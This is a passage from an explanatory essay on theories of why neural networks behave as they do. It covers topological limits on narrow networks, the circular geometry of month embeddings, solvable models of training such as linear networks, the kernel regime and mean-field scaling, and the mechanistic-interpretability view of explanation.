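ReLU layers need a different proof, because ReLU merges points even when the matrix has an inverse. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, proved a theorem that covers them. It applies to networks with n ≥ 2 inputs whose hidden layers each have at most n units and take inputs only from the layer before. For any output of such a network, every connected piece of the set of inputs that produce it extends to infinity.

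Johnson proves this by starting with networks whose layers never merge points. The hidden layers of such a network map the whole input space onto a region, and the inputs that share an output form a flat slice through this region. The slice runs to the edge of the region, which corresponds to infinity in the original space. A ReLU does merge points, because it is flat for negative sums, but replacing the flat part with a curve that rises very slightly prevents this. As the rise shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches ReLU, and Johnson shows that the sets of inputs that share an output still extend to infinity in the limit. The conclusion is therefore exactly true of ReLU networks, even though the proof relies on networks that nobody runs.

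The theorem implies that no network with at most two units per layer can give outputs above some threshold everywhere in the disc and below it everywhere in the ring. In a network this narrow, the inputs that share the centre's output include a path from the centre to far outside the ring. That path has to cross the ring, so some point in the ring has the same output as the centre.

Three ReLU units are enough to separate the disc from the ring. If their weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, their outputs at a distance r from the centre always add up to between about 0.87r and r. The total is therefore below 1/3 in the disc and above 0.57 in the ring, so a threshold of 1/2 separates them.

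Johnson also trained two networks on points from a disc and a ring. One had six hidden layers of two units each, and its boundary between the classes curved around the disc but never closed. The other had one hidden layer of three units, and its boundary formed a loop.

These theorems leave some of the networks' behaviour unexplained. Olah's network with two hidden units still classified 80% of the data correctly, a figure the proof doesn't explain. Training data consist of finitely many points, and Johnson notes that his constraint allows a function to take any values on a set of separate points. For instance, the region for class A could extend out through a narrow channel between two ring points. The theorem therefore explains why the network must be wrong somewhere in the full disc or ring, but not why it made mistakes on its training data. The result for single numbers is stronger, because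 three examples at −1, 0 and 1 guarantee a mistake.

### How many units a network needs

Rabiza infers from Olah's examples that a network needs at least n + 1 units in its hidden layer to classify n-dimensional data. This is false in general, because a single unit is enough in any number of dimensions if a flat boundary separates the classes. For example, one unit can separate numbers below −1/3 from numbers above 1/3. One unit that adds up the brightness of every pixel can also separate bright photographs from dark ones, whether they have a hundred pixels or a million.

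A more restricted claim holds. Suppose class B surrounds some point of class A, so that every path from that point to infinity passes through B. Then a network with n inputs and ReLU or tanh units can't classify every point correctly unless some hidden layer has at least n + 1 units. The argument from monotone functions proves this for n = 1, and Johnson's theorem proves it for larger n. The claim doesn't guarantee that n + 1 units will be enough.

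The theorem also applies only to networks in which each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Johnson cites a result by Raúl Rojas that a network with one unit per layer can separate any two classes of distinct points if every unit also receives the original input. Engineers can therefore get around the theorem by adding connections instead of units.

Linking is another obstacle, besides surrounding. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) study two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space, where neither ring surrounds the other. They use the linking number, an integer that is 1 for simply interlocked rings and 0 for separate ones. If the rings deform continuously, this number can change only when they intersect. A flat boundary can't separate linked rings, so the network has to unlink them first. Ren and Lim find that a narrow ReLU network can't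 do this by deforming the rings and has to fold them.

The linking number is clearly a topological property, but the number of hidden units is a less clear case. Rabiza treats having one hidden unit as topological, and it fits his broad definition, since the count doesn't depend on how someone draws the network. The count by itself is just a size, but it matters in the proofs because it fixes the dimension of the space a layer maps the data into, and dimension is a topological property. The proofs also require that one class surround the other. The same narrow network would separate classes that lie side by side, so the explanation is topological largely because of the data's shape.

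It is unknown how often real data have such a shape. Olah doubts that images of cats completely surround images of dogs, but he thinks subtler tangles are plausible. He also notes that wider networks would easily classify the data in his examples. So far, these theorems explain the limits of small networks much better than the successes of large ones.

### Dependence and correlation in larger networks

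Research on the topology of larger networks rarely includes a proof that the outcome was necessary. Rabiza examines several studies and finds that some show dependence, while many show only correlation.

Some of his best evidence comes from graph neural networks, which take graphs as input. One such network might predict that a person plays basketball because the person belongs to a close group of friends who like ball games. The tool CF-GNNExplainer looks for the smallest set of connections whose removal changes the prediction, then runs the network again without them. This shows directly that the prediction depends on those connections. However, this method explains a single output and relies on an experiment instead of a theorem.

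Rickard Gabrielsson and Gunnar Carlsson studied image networks, whose first layer contains small pattern detectors called filters. Across many networks the filters formed a loop, as if each detected an edge at a slightly different angle. The researchers then trained three versions of a network on handwritten digits, with the filters fixed in an ideal loop in the first, fixed at random in the second, and free to change in the third. The version with the ideal loop was substantially more accurate on a different collection of digit images. Rabiza regards this as some of the clearest experimental evidence available, but notes that it only shows that adding a loop helps. Gabrielsson and Carlsson didn't test removing a loop that a network had already learned.

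Julian Stier and Michael Granitzer generated 10,000 architectures from random graphs with 50 to 500 points and 97 to 4,365 connections, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. They measured the eccentricity of each point, its distance to the furthest point in the graph. Networks whose points varied more in eccentricity tended to be more accurate. Nobody changed this variation while holding everything else fixed, so the result is a correlation. Rabiza still thinks the correlation may reflect real dependence, because short paths help training signals travel and long paths allow more complex calculations. That is plausible, but the networks also differed greatly in size, which could have affected both their eccentricity and their accuracy.

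Rabiza is more sceptical of a study by Adam Spannaus and colleagues, who used an algorithm called Mapper to draw a network's predictions as a graph in which similar documents form clusters. Online posts about atheism and religion formed scattered, overlapping clusters, and the network often confused them. The researchers suggested that the network was likely to misclassify documents in such regions. But Mapper only summarises what the network has already done. Rabiza concludes that the graph makes the errors easier to understand but doesn't satisfy the third condition.

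Correlations can still be useful for prediction. Ciprian Corneanu and colleagues measured holes in the pattern of correlations between units' activity, and used them to predict a network's accuracy on new images to within 4.6 to 8.45%, without test data. Rabiza notes that this doesn't establish whether accuracy depends on the holes. In another case, a classifier's output depended on a graph's structure only because its designers had written that rule into it. Rabiza considers such dependence trivial.

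A critic could object that most of these studies aren't explanations. Rabiza largely agrees, and calls the weaker ones candidate explanations. He adds that experiments are difficult because changing one topological property usually changes others too. This is a good reason to accept other kinds of evidence, but it doesn't make a correlation stronger evidence.

Another objection is that these explanations are really about causal mechanisms. Rabiza replies that even when they include causal details, the topology is what explains the behaviour, and that causal and topological explanations can answer different questions. His reply works well for Olah's examples, because tracing the signals through one narrow network would show why its particular weights failed, but not why all possible weights would. The reply is less convincing for the 10,000 architectures, where the reason to believe that the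 outcome depends on topology is a causal account of how signals travel during training.

### Seasons, months and a premise about language

Mathematical necessity can also be one step in an explanation that starts from a measured fact. Language models represent each word by a list of numbers. When researchers plot the main ways the lists for the twelve months differ, the months form a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace this circle to how often words appear near each other in text (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026).

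The four seasons are enough to show how this works. Suppose each pair of seasons has a score for how often the two appear together, and the score depends only on how far apart they are in the year. A season scores 5 with itself, 3 with each of its neighbours and 1 with the opposite season. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
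| Winter | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Spring | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Autumn | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Simple word-embedding models assign each word a list of numbers so that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding the results roughly gives that pair's score in the table. These lists come from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that change only in scale when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is called the eigenvalue.

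The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) assigns 1 to winter, −1 to summer and 0 to the other seasons. Multiplying winter's row by this pattern gives 5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 1 × (−1) + 3 × 0 = 4. The other rows give 0, −4 and 0, so the result is 4 times the original pattern. Shifting the pattern by one season gives (0, 1, 0, −1), which also has the eigenvalue 4. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 12, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has the eigenvalue 0.

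The pattern with eigenvalue 12 treats all the seasons alike, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two patterns with eigenvalue 4 do, and they give each season two coordinates:

winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1)

These points are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order. The model scales each coordinate by a factor that depends on its eigenvalue. The two eigenvalues are equal, so the circle keeps its shape.

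The same happens with other scores. If each season has a score of a with itself, b with each neighbour and c with the opposite season, the eigenvalues are a + 2b + c, a − c, a − c and a − 2b + c. The repeated pair is mathematically necessary. But the circle is the main difference between the seasons only if b is greater than c, meaning that neighbours appear together more often than opposites. With scores of 5, 1, 3 and 1, the eigenvalues would be 10, 2, 2 and 6, and the main difference would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

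The circle also depends on the symmetry of the scores. If only the score for winter and summer rose from 1 to 3, the eigenvalues of the two patterns would be 2 and 4 instead of both being 4, and the circle would become an ellipse. The theorem guarantees a circle if the scores are symmetric, but it doesn't guarantee that people write about the seasons symmetrically.

Karkada and colleagues prove the general result for any number of evenly spaced words in a cycle. They tested it on word embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The months formed the predicted circle in both. The researchers left out "May" when finding the main differences between the Wikipedia embeddings, because it is also a common verb. The theory predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't repeat, and this appeared too. The Wikipedia curve had kinks at the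 two world wars, which have unusually many articles. The shape was therefore distorted where the symmetry failed, as we would expect if the shape depends on the symmetry.

Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about which months appear together, and the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. The circle therefore doesn't depend on that information alone. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but number words such as "one" and "two" did not restore it. The experiment corrected the explanation by showing that the relevant structure belongs to a large part of the vocabulary and not just to the names of the months.

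*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested the months again on a smaller collection of 17 million words. The average scores for pairs of months the same distance apart accounted for 87% of the variation in the individual scores, so the symmetry was close but not perfect. The similarity between the predicted and actual positions of the months averaged 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the names. This text also came from Wikipedia, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of writing.

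Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, two chords appear close together about as often as the pair made by shifting both in pitch or turning both upside down. From this symmetry, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The predicted positions matched the actual ones with a similarity of 0.98. This is better evidence than another test on months would be, because the same reasoning predicted a different shape for a different symmetry.

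Jha and colleagues' objection about honeycombs applies here too, because someone who asks why a model places the months on a circle usually doesn't know that the text is symmetric. But the theorem shows why music by Bach and text about months lead to different but equally regular shapes, which the measurements alone can't show.

The proof also covers fewer cases than the tests do. It applies only to simple word-embedding models and assumes that the full table of scores has no negative eigenvalues, but the table from Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues offer a weaker assumption under which the predictions still hold, but they can typically predict only the relative sizes and shapes of the patterns, not their overall size. Gemma 2 2B has many layers and adjusts its representation of a word to the context, which the theory doesn't describe.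 No one has yet proved that its representations of the months had to form a circle. The reason to think they do so because of the same mechanism as in the simple model is that the two results look alike.

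## The view that solvable models explain how networks learn

Many theorists of deep learning study simple models to explain complicated networks, as Karkada and colleagues did with the months. They choose a network simple enough to solve exactly, work out why it behaves as it does, and expect to find the same mechanism in networks that nobody can solve. Unlike Euler's graph, which described Königsberg exactly, a solvable network misdescribes every network in practical use, so a proof alone can't show that it explains them. The case that it does depends mostly on whether changing the model has the same effect as making the same change to a real network.

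### The case for a learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging and proposed calling it learning mechanics, although a reviewer on the Alignment Forum, in *Quick paper review*, questions whether they establish that there will be such a theory. In physics, mechanics describes how forces move objects. During training, a network's weights move through the space of all possible weights, and the slopes of the loss act as the forces. Simon and colleagues offer five bodies of work as evidence that this movement has a simple description:

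1. Solvable settings. Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks, including linear ones.
2. Limits. A network's equations often become simpler as its width or depth grows without bound.
3. Simple laws. Large-scale quantities such as the test loss often follow short formulas, even though single weights don't.
4. Hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Theorists have worked out how some of them depend on each other. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples in each training step often barely changes training, as long as the network sees the same number of examples overall.
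5. Universality. Networks of different designs often end up alike. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. A fundamental theory starts from the rules of training. Theorists may temporarily assume something about the weights, but they must eventually derive it. A comprehensive theory covers the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together, but leaves out most of the detail. An intuitive theory is simple enough to take the mystery out of deep learning, and a useful one reduces trial and error. Humility means stating where the theory breaks down, and Simon and colleagues expect theirs to fail for many small or specially built networks.

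Simon and colleagues don't define explanation, but they show what they want from one by treating a regularity in training as a fact to be explained. When gradient descent trains a network on all the data at once, the sharpness of the loss (its curvature in the most curved direction) usually rises until it is close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. A short calculation gives part of the explanation. In a valley with curvature h, the loss is ½hθ² and its slope is hθ, so one step of gradient descent changes θ to (1 − ηh)θ. If h is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, and θ swings from side to side by growing amounts. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, and at a curvature of 25 each step multiplies θ by −1.5. Real loss surfaces are not perfect parabolas, and their extra bends turn these swings into movement towards flatter regions, which keeps the sharpness near the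 threshold.

The calculation also implies that halving the learning rate should double the level of the plateau, and experiments on three architectures with several learning rates fit the formula. Simon and colleagues still regard the explanation as incomplete, because nobody has a quantitative account of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

An explanation in this sense derives a fact about trained networks from the architecture, data, task and learning rule, and so shows which of these the fact depends on. Kunin emphasises this dependence in *Learning mechanics*, an interview by Imbue, the AI company where Simon is a research fellow. He says that engineers design a bridge directly but design only the conditions under which a network forms, and that a theory should show how those early choices affect the final product. This is close to Woodward's account of explanation through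 counterfactual dependence. The direction of explanation is usually clear too, because engineers choose the architecture and data before the trained network exists.

Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to two standard models in physics. The harmonic oscillator is a weight on an ideal spring, whose pull is proportional to how far it stretches. Real springs deviate from this, but *Thoughts on learning mechanics* points out that the same equation keeps coming up. It appears in the study of pendulums, electromagnetic fields and quantum fields. The Ising model is a grid of arrows that each point up or down, with neighbours tending to line up. It is a crude model of a magnet, but near a critical point it also describes how a liquid turns into a gas.

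The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because physicists can explain why the oscillator describes so many systems. Almost any smooth energy curve looks like a parabola near its lowest point, so most things swing like a weight on a spring when nudged slightly from rest. The linear network has only part of such a justification. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero (tanh(0.1) is about 0.0997), so a tanh network with small starting weights is nearly linear at first. The approximation gets worse as the weights grow (tanh(1) is about 0.76), and it never holds for ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Most of the support for the linear network therefore has to come from comparing it with nonlinear networks.

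### A linear network learns the strongest pattern first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of a linear network with one hidden layer. *Neural networks* (2023) describes an exact solution for the whole course of training as a "gold standard" of understanding. Linear networks are a rare case where theorists have such a solution.

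Suppose a network receives the name of a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose and must output its properties. This example adapts one from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). All four things grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

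The singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks this table of properties into patterns called modes. Each mode has a strength s and pairs a distinction among the items with the properties that go with it. Modes for broad distinctions are stronger here because more properties go with those distinctions.

To fit a mode, the network has to build up a connection of strength s. The strength it has built so far, a, is the product of two weights: p, which leads into the hidden layer, and q, which leads out of it. If the modes don't interfere with each other, each one contributes ½(s − pq)² to the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent then gives

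τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ is a unit of time that is longer when the learning rate is smaller. Since a = pq, the product rule gives τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If p and q start out equal they stay equal, because their equations mirror each other. In that case p² + q² = 2a, so

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it runs out of food. If a starts at a₀, the solution is

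a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)]

Setting a = s/2 gives the time at which the mode reaches half its final strength:

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 takes (τ/8) ln 399, or about 0.75τ, and a mode of strength 1 takes (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.3τ. The four living things give the following times:

| Mode | Strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.05τ |
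| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 1.49τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 2.30τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 2.30τ |

The network learns the modes in this order because it multiplies p and q. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so both change very slowly while they are small. A stronger mode makes both weights grow faster, and each weight's growth speeds up the other's, so the stronger mode's lead widens.

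A network without a hidden layer has one weight b for each mode, which follows τ db/dt = s − b. If b starts at zero, it reaches half the mode's strength s after τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, whatever the value of s. The two networks can compute the same functions if the hidden layer is wide enough, so the hidden layer causes the entire difference in timing.

Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct. If a₀ is one millionth, the value Saxe and colleagues used in their simulations, the modes of strength 4 and 1 reach half strength at about 1.9τ and 6.9τ. The stronger mode has nearly finished by 2.2τ and the weaker one has barely begun by 5.8τ, so the loss stays almost level between those times and then drops.

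The model is supposed to explain why real networks often learn in stages, starting with the strongest or simplest pattern. A nonlinear network in earlier work by Rogers and McClelland first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with a linear network and a tanh network, both trained on 32 items with 1,000 features arranged in a family tree. The formula matched both reasonably well, although the simulated networks learned somewhat later than it predicted. The researchers warned that the match for the tanh network probably depends on the task.

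The solution also predicts temporary mistakes. The first mode captures only the average across items, and since one item in four flies, it gives every item a score of 0.25 for flying. The second mode separates animals from plants, and since one of the two animals flies, the salmon's score rises to 0.5. The third mode separates the canary from the salmon and brings the salmon's score back to 0. In a network without a hidden layer, the modes grow in step and their effects on the salmon's score cancel out, so it never rises. Saxe and colleagues connect these mistakes with children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. This supports the model, because the same equation accounts for a second pattern that doesn't look much like the first.

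The 2018 paper calls learning from broad distinctions to fine ones an inevitable consequence of training on data with a family-tree structure. The proof establishes this only for deep linear networks with uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights. The exact solution also requires starting weights that keep the modes from interacting. The claim that real networks learn in stages for the same reason is an inference from the similarity between their learning curves and those of the linear model.

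The model also leaves out most of what makes neural networks useful. A linear network can't separate numbers near zero from those on either side, but two ReLU units can. The solution also doesn't explain why networks generalise, since linear networks with and without a hidden layer compute the same function once training is complete. Simon and colleagues mention the hypothesis that learning strong patterns first helps separate signal from noise, which would matter if training stopped early.

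If the explanation is right, strengthening a pattern in the data should make a real network learn it earlier, shrinking the starting weights should lengthen the plateaus, and removing the hidden layer should remove the stages. Saxe and colleagues also used the model to find better starting weights for deep networks. Certain random weights, which preserve the lengths of the signals passing through each layer, keep a linear network's learning time from growing with depth. With suitably tuned units, the same starting weights also kept training signals from fading or blowing up in deep nonlinear networks. This is better evidence than a matching curve, because the researchers changed something that matters in the linear model and saw a related benefit in networks the model doesn't describe.

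### The kernel regime

A linear network is linear in its inputs but not in its weights. The other standard solvable model is the reverse. Let θ₀ be a network's starting weights, and let ∇f(x; θ₀) be the list of rates at which the output for x changes as each weight changes. If the weights stay close to θ₀, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ. The list ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a set of features of the input that training can't change.

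Let eᵢ be the error on training example i, meaning the network's output minus the correct answer, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. In units where the learning rate is 1, gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights by

dθ/dt = −[e₁ ∇f(x₁; θ₀) + e₂ ∇f(x₂; θ₀) + …]

The error on example j therefore changes as

deⱼ/dt = −[K(xⱼ, x₁) e₁ + K(xⱼ, x₂) e₂ + …]

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

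K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a step that corrects the answer for x′ also shifts the answer for x. Because K doesn't change during training, the equation for the errors is linear. Suppose there are two training examples, and K is 2 for each example with itself and 1 between them. The sum of the two errors then shrinks as e^(−3t), and their difference as e^(−t). After one unit of time, about 5% of the sum and 37% of the difference remain, so the network first corrects the errors that similar examples share.

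For a real network the same equation holds with a kernel that changes as the weights move, so the approximation is good only if the kernel stays nearly fixed. Great width can ensure this, depending on how theorists scale the network as it grows. Take one hidden layer of n units,

f(x) = (α/n) · [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)]

where φ is a function such as ReLU or tanh, and aᵢ is now the output weight of unit i, not the strength of a mode. A rough count shows how far the weights have to move to fit the data:

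1. The output changes by about α/n for each unit of change in one weight, so a learning rate η moves that weight by about ηα/n.
2. That movement changes the output by about (α/n) × (ηα/n). There are roughly n weights, and their effects add up to ηα²/n.
3. The output needs to change by about 1 to fit the data, so η has to be about n/α².
4. Each weight therefore moves by about (n/α²) × (α/n) = 1/α.

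If α = √n, each weight moves by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. In the infinite-width limit, each weight's movement shrinks to zero, but the movements of all the units together still change the output. The kernel is an average over the units, so in this limit it stays fixed and has the same value for every random start. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) gives the corresponding result for deep networks, where the weighted sum inside each hidden unit also changes by about 1/√n.

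In this limit, a network's architecture determines its kernel, and the kernel determines which patterns the network learns quickly. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can use the kernel to predict such networks' test error accurately for any target function. The kernel regime would therefore explain why a real network learns some patterns faster than others if changing the architecture changed the kernel, and the patterns the network learned quickly changed accordingly. But this explanation applies only while the kernel stays nearly fixed. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a smaller task, comes close to this condition.

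The internal features of real networks often change during ordinary training, and kernel models tend to overestimate how much data such networks need. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren, two researchers at Principles of Intelligence, say that in the settings studied so far, networks in the kernel regime only memorise clock arithmetic. Ordinary networks can learn to solve sums they haven't seen, so the explanation must involve something the kernel model omits.

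### A scaling under which features move

Since each weight moves by about 1/α, keeping α at 1 as the network grows means that each weight moves by about 1 however many units there are, and the network still learns features at infinite width. Theorists call this mean-field scaling for networks with one hidden layer. Its extension to deep networks is the maximal update parameterisation, or µP.

With α = 1, the output is the average of aφ(w·x) over all the units. If the learning rate is n, as the estimate requires, each unit follows

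da/dt = −[e₁ φ(w·x₁) + e₂ φ(w·x₂) + …]

and a similar equation for w. Its movement depends only on its own weights and on the errors of the whole network. The errors in turn depend on the average over all units, to which any single unit contributes almost nothing. Theorists can therefore stop following individual units and track how the weights are distributed across the whole population.

Dmitry and Lauren compare a unit in a network to a bakery in an economy. The economy affects the bakery, but one bakery closing doesn't noticeably affect the economy, even though the economy consists of such businesses. They tested the idea on a wide network with two inputs, whose hidden weights had formed a clover-leaf pattern during training. They then trained 2,048 new units one at a time, each responding only to the finished network. Together the new units formed the same clover leaf and reached a very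 similar loss. When the researchers used an unsuitable network as the background, the new units didn't reproduce its pattern.

The two limits compare as follows for one hidden layer:

| | Kernel scaling | Mean-field or maximal-update scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Constant α | √n | 1 |
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Output before training, at infinite width | Random | Zero |
| Movement of each unit's weights | About 1/√n | About 1 |
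| Kernel during training | Fixed | Changes |
| What the theory tracks | The errors | The errors and the distribution of weights |

Both limits assume infinite width, so the difference between them comes entirely from the scaling. A network's width therefore doesn't explain why it fails to learn features, since an equally wide network with α = 1 does learn them.

Researchers can test the role of α in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues trained their 200-unit network to imitate one with three hidden units. With α = 0.1, the weights grew a lot and gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network. With α = 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. This agrees with the rough estimate that the weights should move about 300 times as far when α = 0.1.

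Atanasov and colleagues made a similar comparison with image-recognition networks trained for a short time on small photographs. They widened a network of width 64 using either kernel scaling or µP. Widening raised the test loss under kernel scaling and lowered it under µP. The two versions were identical at width 64, so the scaling alone accounts for the difference. This supports the claim that greater width helps these networks because of feature learning.

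The same theory gives a rule for adjusting the learning rate as a network grows. With the usual settings, the best learning rate for a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) falls as the network gets wider. Under µP it stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. In the interview for Imbue, Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know which quantities to keep the same in the full-sized bridge. The method's success doesn't show that the infinite-width theory is a complete explanation. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory describes what happens eventually as width grows, but doesn't explain why the best settings stabilise so early in that growth.

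Dmitry and Lauren report that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel also used the mean-field approach to work out the distribution of weights in a wide network that adds numbers on a clock face. Researchers had already found, by inspecting trained networks, that these networks add using trigonometry, and the derivation produced the same method. The theory also predicts what share of all possible sums the network needs to see before it switches from memorising to generalising, so it shows what would have to change for the network to fail. However, it assumes Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent. In Bayesian learning, the final weights are drawn at random, and weights that fit the data are more likely to be drawn. Dmitry and Lauren say that the two kinds of learning often produce similar structures, but the derivation doesn't prove that they do so here.

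It is less clear how to describe the change from one regime to the other. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the network's units taking on specialised roles to a material becoming ordered. They add that whether the transition is sharp depends on the model. A finite network can have any value of α between the two limits, so anyone who uses one limit to explain the network has to say why it is close enough to that limit.

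### Solvable models with nonlinearities and attention

The features of a linear network change during training, but the network can compute only linear functions. Kernel models can compute nonlinear functions, but their features are fixed. Real networks compute nonlinear functions using features that change, and researchers have recently been looking for solvable models that do the same.

Several groups solved networks with squared units in 2025. Simon and colleagues cite papers by Erba, Ben Arous, Defilippis, Ren and their co-authors that give exact results for how such networks train and how well they perform when they are very large. A simple case shows why squares are convenient. Let each hidden unit output (w·x)², so that doubling the input quadruples the output. Suppose that the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, and that the target is a sum of such squares along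 perpendicular directions, each with a strength s. Suppose also that each unit starts out pointing along one of these directions, and subtract the average from both the output and the target. The loss then splits into separate terms proportional to (s − r²)², where r is the length of w. With a suitable unit of time, gradient descent gives

τ dr/dt = r(s − r²)

and the strength a = r² obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

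This is the same equation as for the linear network, so the squared network also learns its strongest pattern first. In the linear network p multiplies q, and here r multiplies itself. Learning in stages therefore depends on weights that multiply each other, and not on linearity, which is the linear model's most obviously false assumption. This makes the linear model a more plausible explanation of staged learning in real networks. But the squared network requires special data, and its units are not ReLUs.

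One part of the linear solution carries over exactly to ReLU networks. In the linear network, p² − q² stays constant throughout training, so weights that start equal stay equal. This follows from a symmetry, since doubling p and halving q leaves the output unchanged. A ReLU unit has the same symmetry, so under very small steps the squared length of wᵢ minus aᵢ² also stays constant. Ordinary training changes these quantities slightly, in ways theorists can predict.

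Attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word in a text affects the representation of another, also involves a product of two sets of weights. The transformer uses one set to compute a "query" for one word and the other set to compute a "key" for the other word, then multiplies the query and key together to get a score. Simon and colleagues note that the resulting symmetry gives attention its own conserved quantities. They also cite solvable nonlinear models of attention by Zhang and colleagues and by Boncoraglio and colleagues, both from 2025. The product alone doesn't imply that attention learns in stages, because a real transformer turns these scores into proportions and passes the result through many more layers.

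Other theorists have solved tasks in which the target depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. A network that learns features can find those combinations, and provably needs fewer examples than a kernel method. Montanari and Wang (2026), among others, describe how the first-layer weights of wide networks grow in the relevant directions. In these tasks the advantage comes from the structure of the target, so feature learning should help less with data without it.

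Theorists must also choose how to take the limit of infinite depth. In many deep networks, each layer adds a correction to a running signal. Shrinking each correction in proportion to 1/depth makes the signal change smoothly from layer to layer, while shrinking it in proportion to 1/√depth makes the signal wander randomly. Dey and colleagues reported in 2025 that transformers scaled in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more. Simon and colleagues also list a general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning first among their open problems, because each existing model isolates one mechanism and usually needs its own assumptions about the data.

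## The view that idealised models fall short of explaining

Sceptics accept that a solvable model can behave like a real network, but deny that this resemblance is an explanation. Some hold that explaining a network means tracing the causes inside it, which a model of a different, simpler network cannot do. Others accept that even a very simple and false model can explain a real network, but only if there is evidence that the model's mechanism also operates in that network. They think this evidence is often missing.

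### Tracing the causes inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained network apart to find out what its components do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four conditions on the explanations it seeks:

1. Model-level. The explanation concerns the network itself, and not the larger system around it, which may include prompts, tools or other networks.
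2. Ontic. The explanation refers to things that really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with "epistemic" explanations, which aim to make something understandable or predictable and may use idealisations to do so.
3. Causal-mechanistic. The explanation follows the causes from input to output without gaps. A correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough.
4. Falsifiable. Tests could show the explanation to be wrong.

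On this view, an explanation must also do more than give the correct outputs. A table of all possible sums gives the same answers as a network that adds perfectly, but it doesn't show how the network adds. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer.

Most solvable models fail these conditions. No real network is infinitely wide, and the kernel equation describes how errors shrink during training, not how signals pass through a trained network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining one kind of research, and they say that other kinds can be useful. They don't conclude that models which fail the conditions explain nothing. The sceptical view goes further and holds that any explanation of a network must meet their conditions.

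The best argument for going beyond idealised models comes from Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They criticise using separate tools to explain single outputs, but one of their points also applies to solvable models. Programmers choose a network's architecture, and training then creates a structure that nobody specified. Kästner and Crook argue that people need to know this learned structure to anticipate how the network will behave in new situations.

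They give the example of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had not revealed this weakness. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words. This finding explained the mistake and allowed researchers to predict similar ones.

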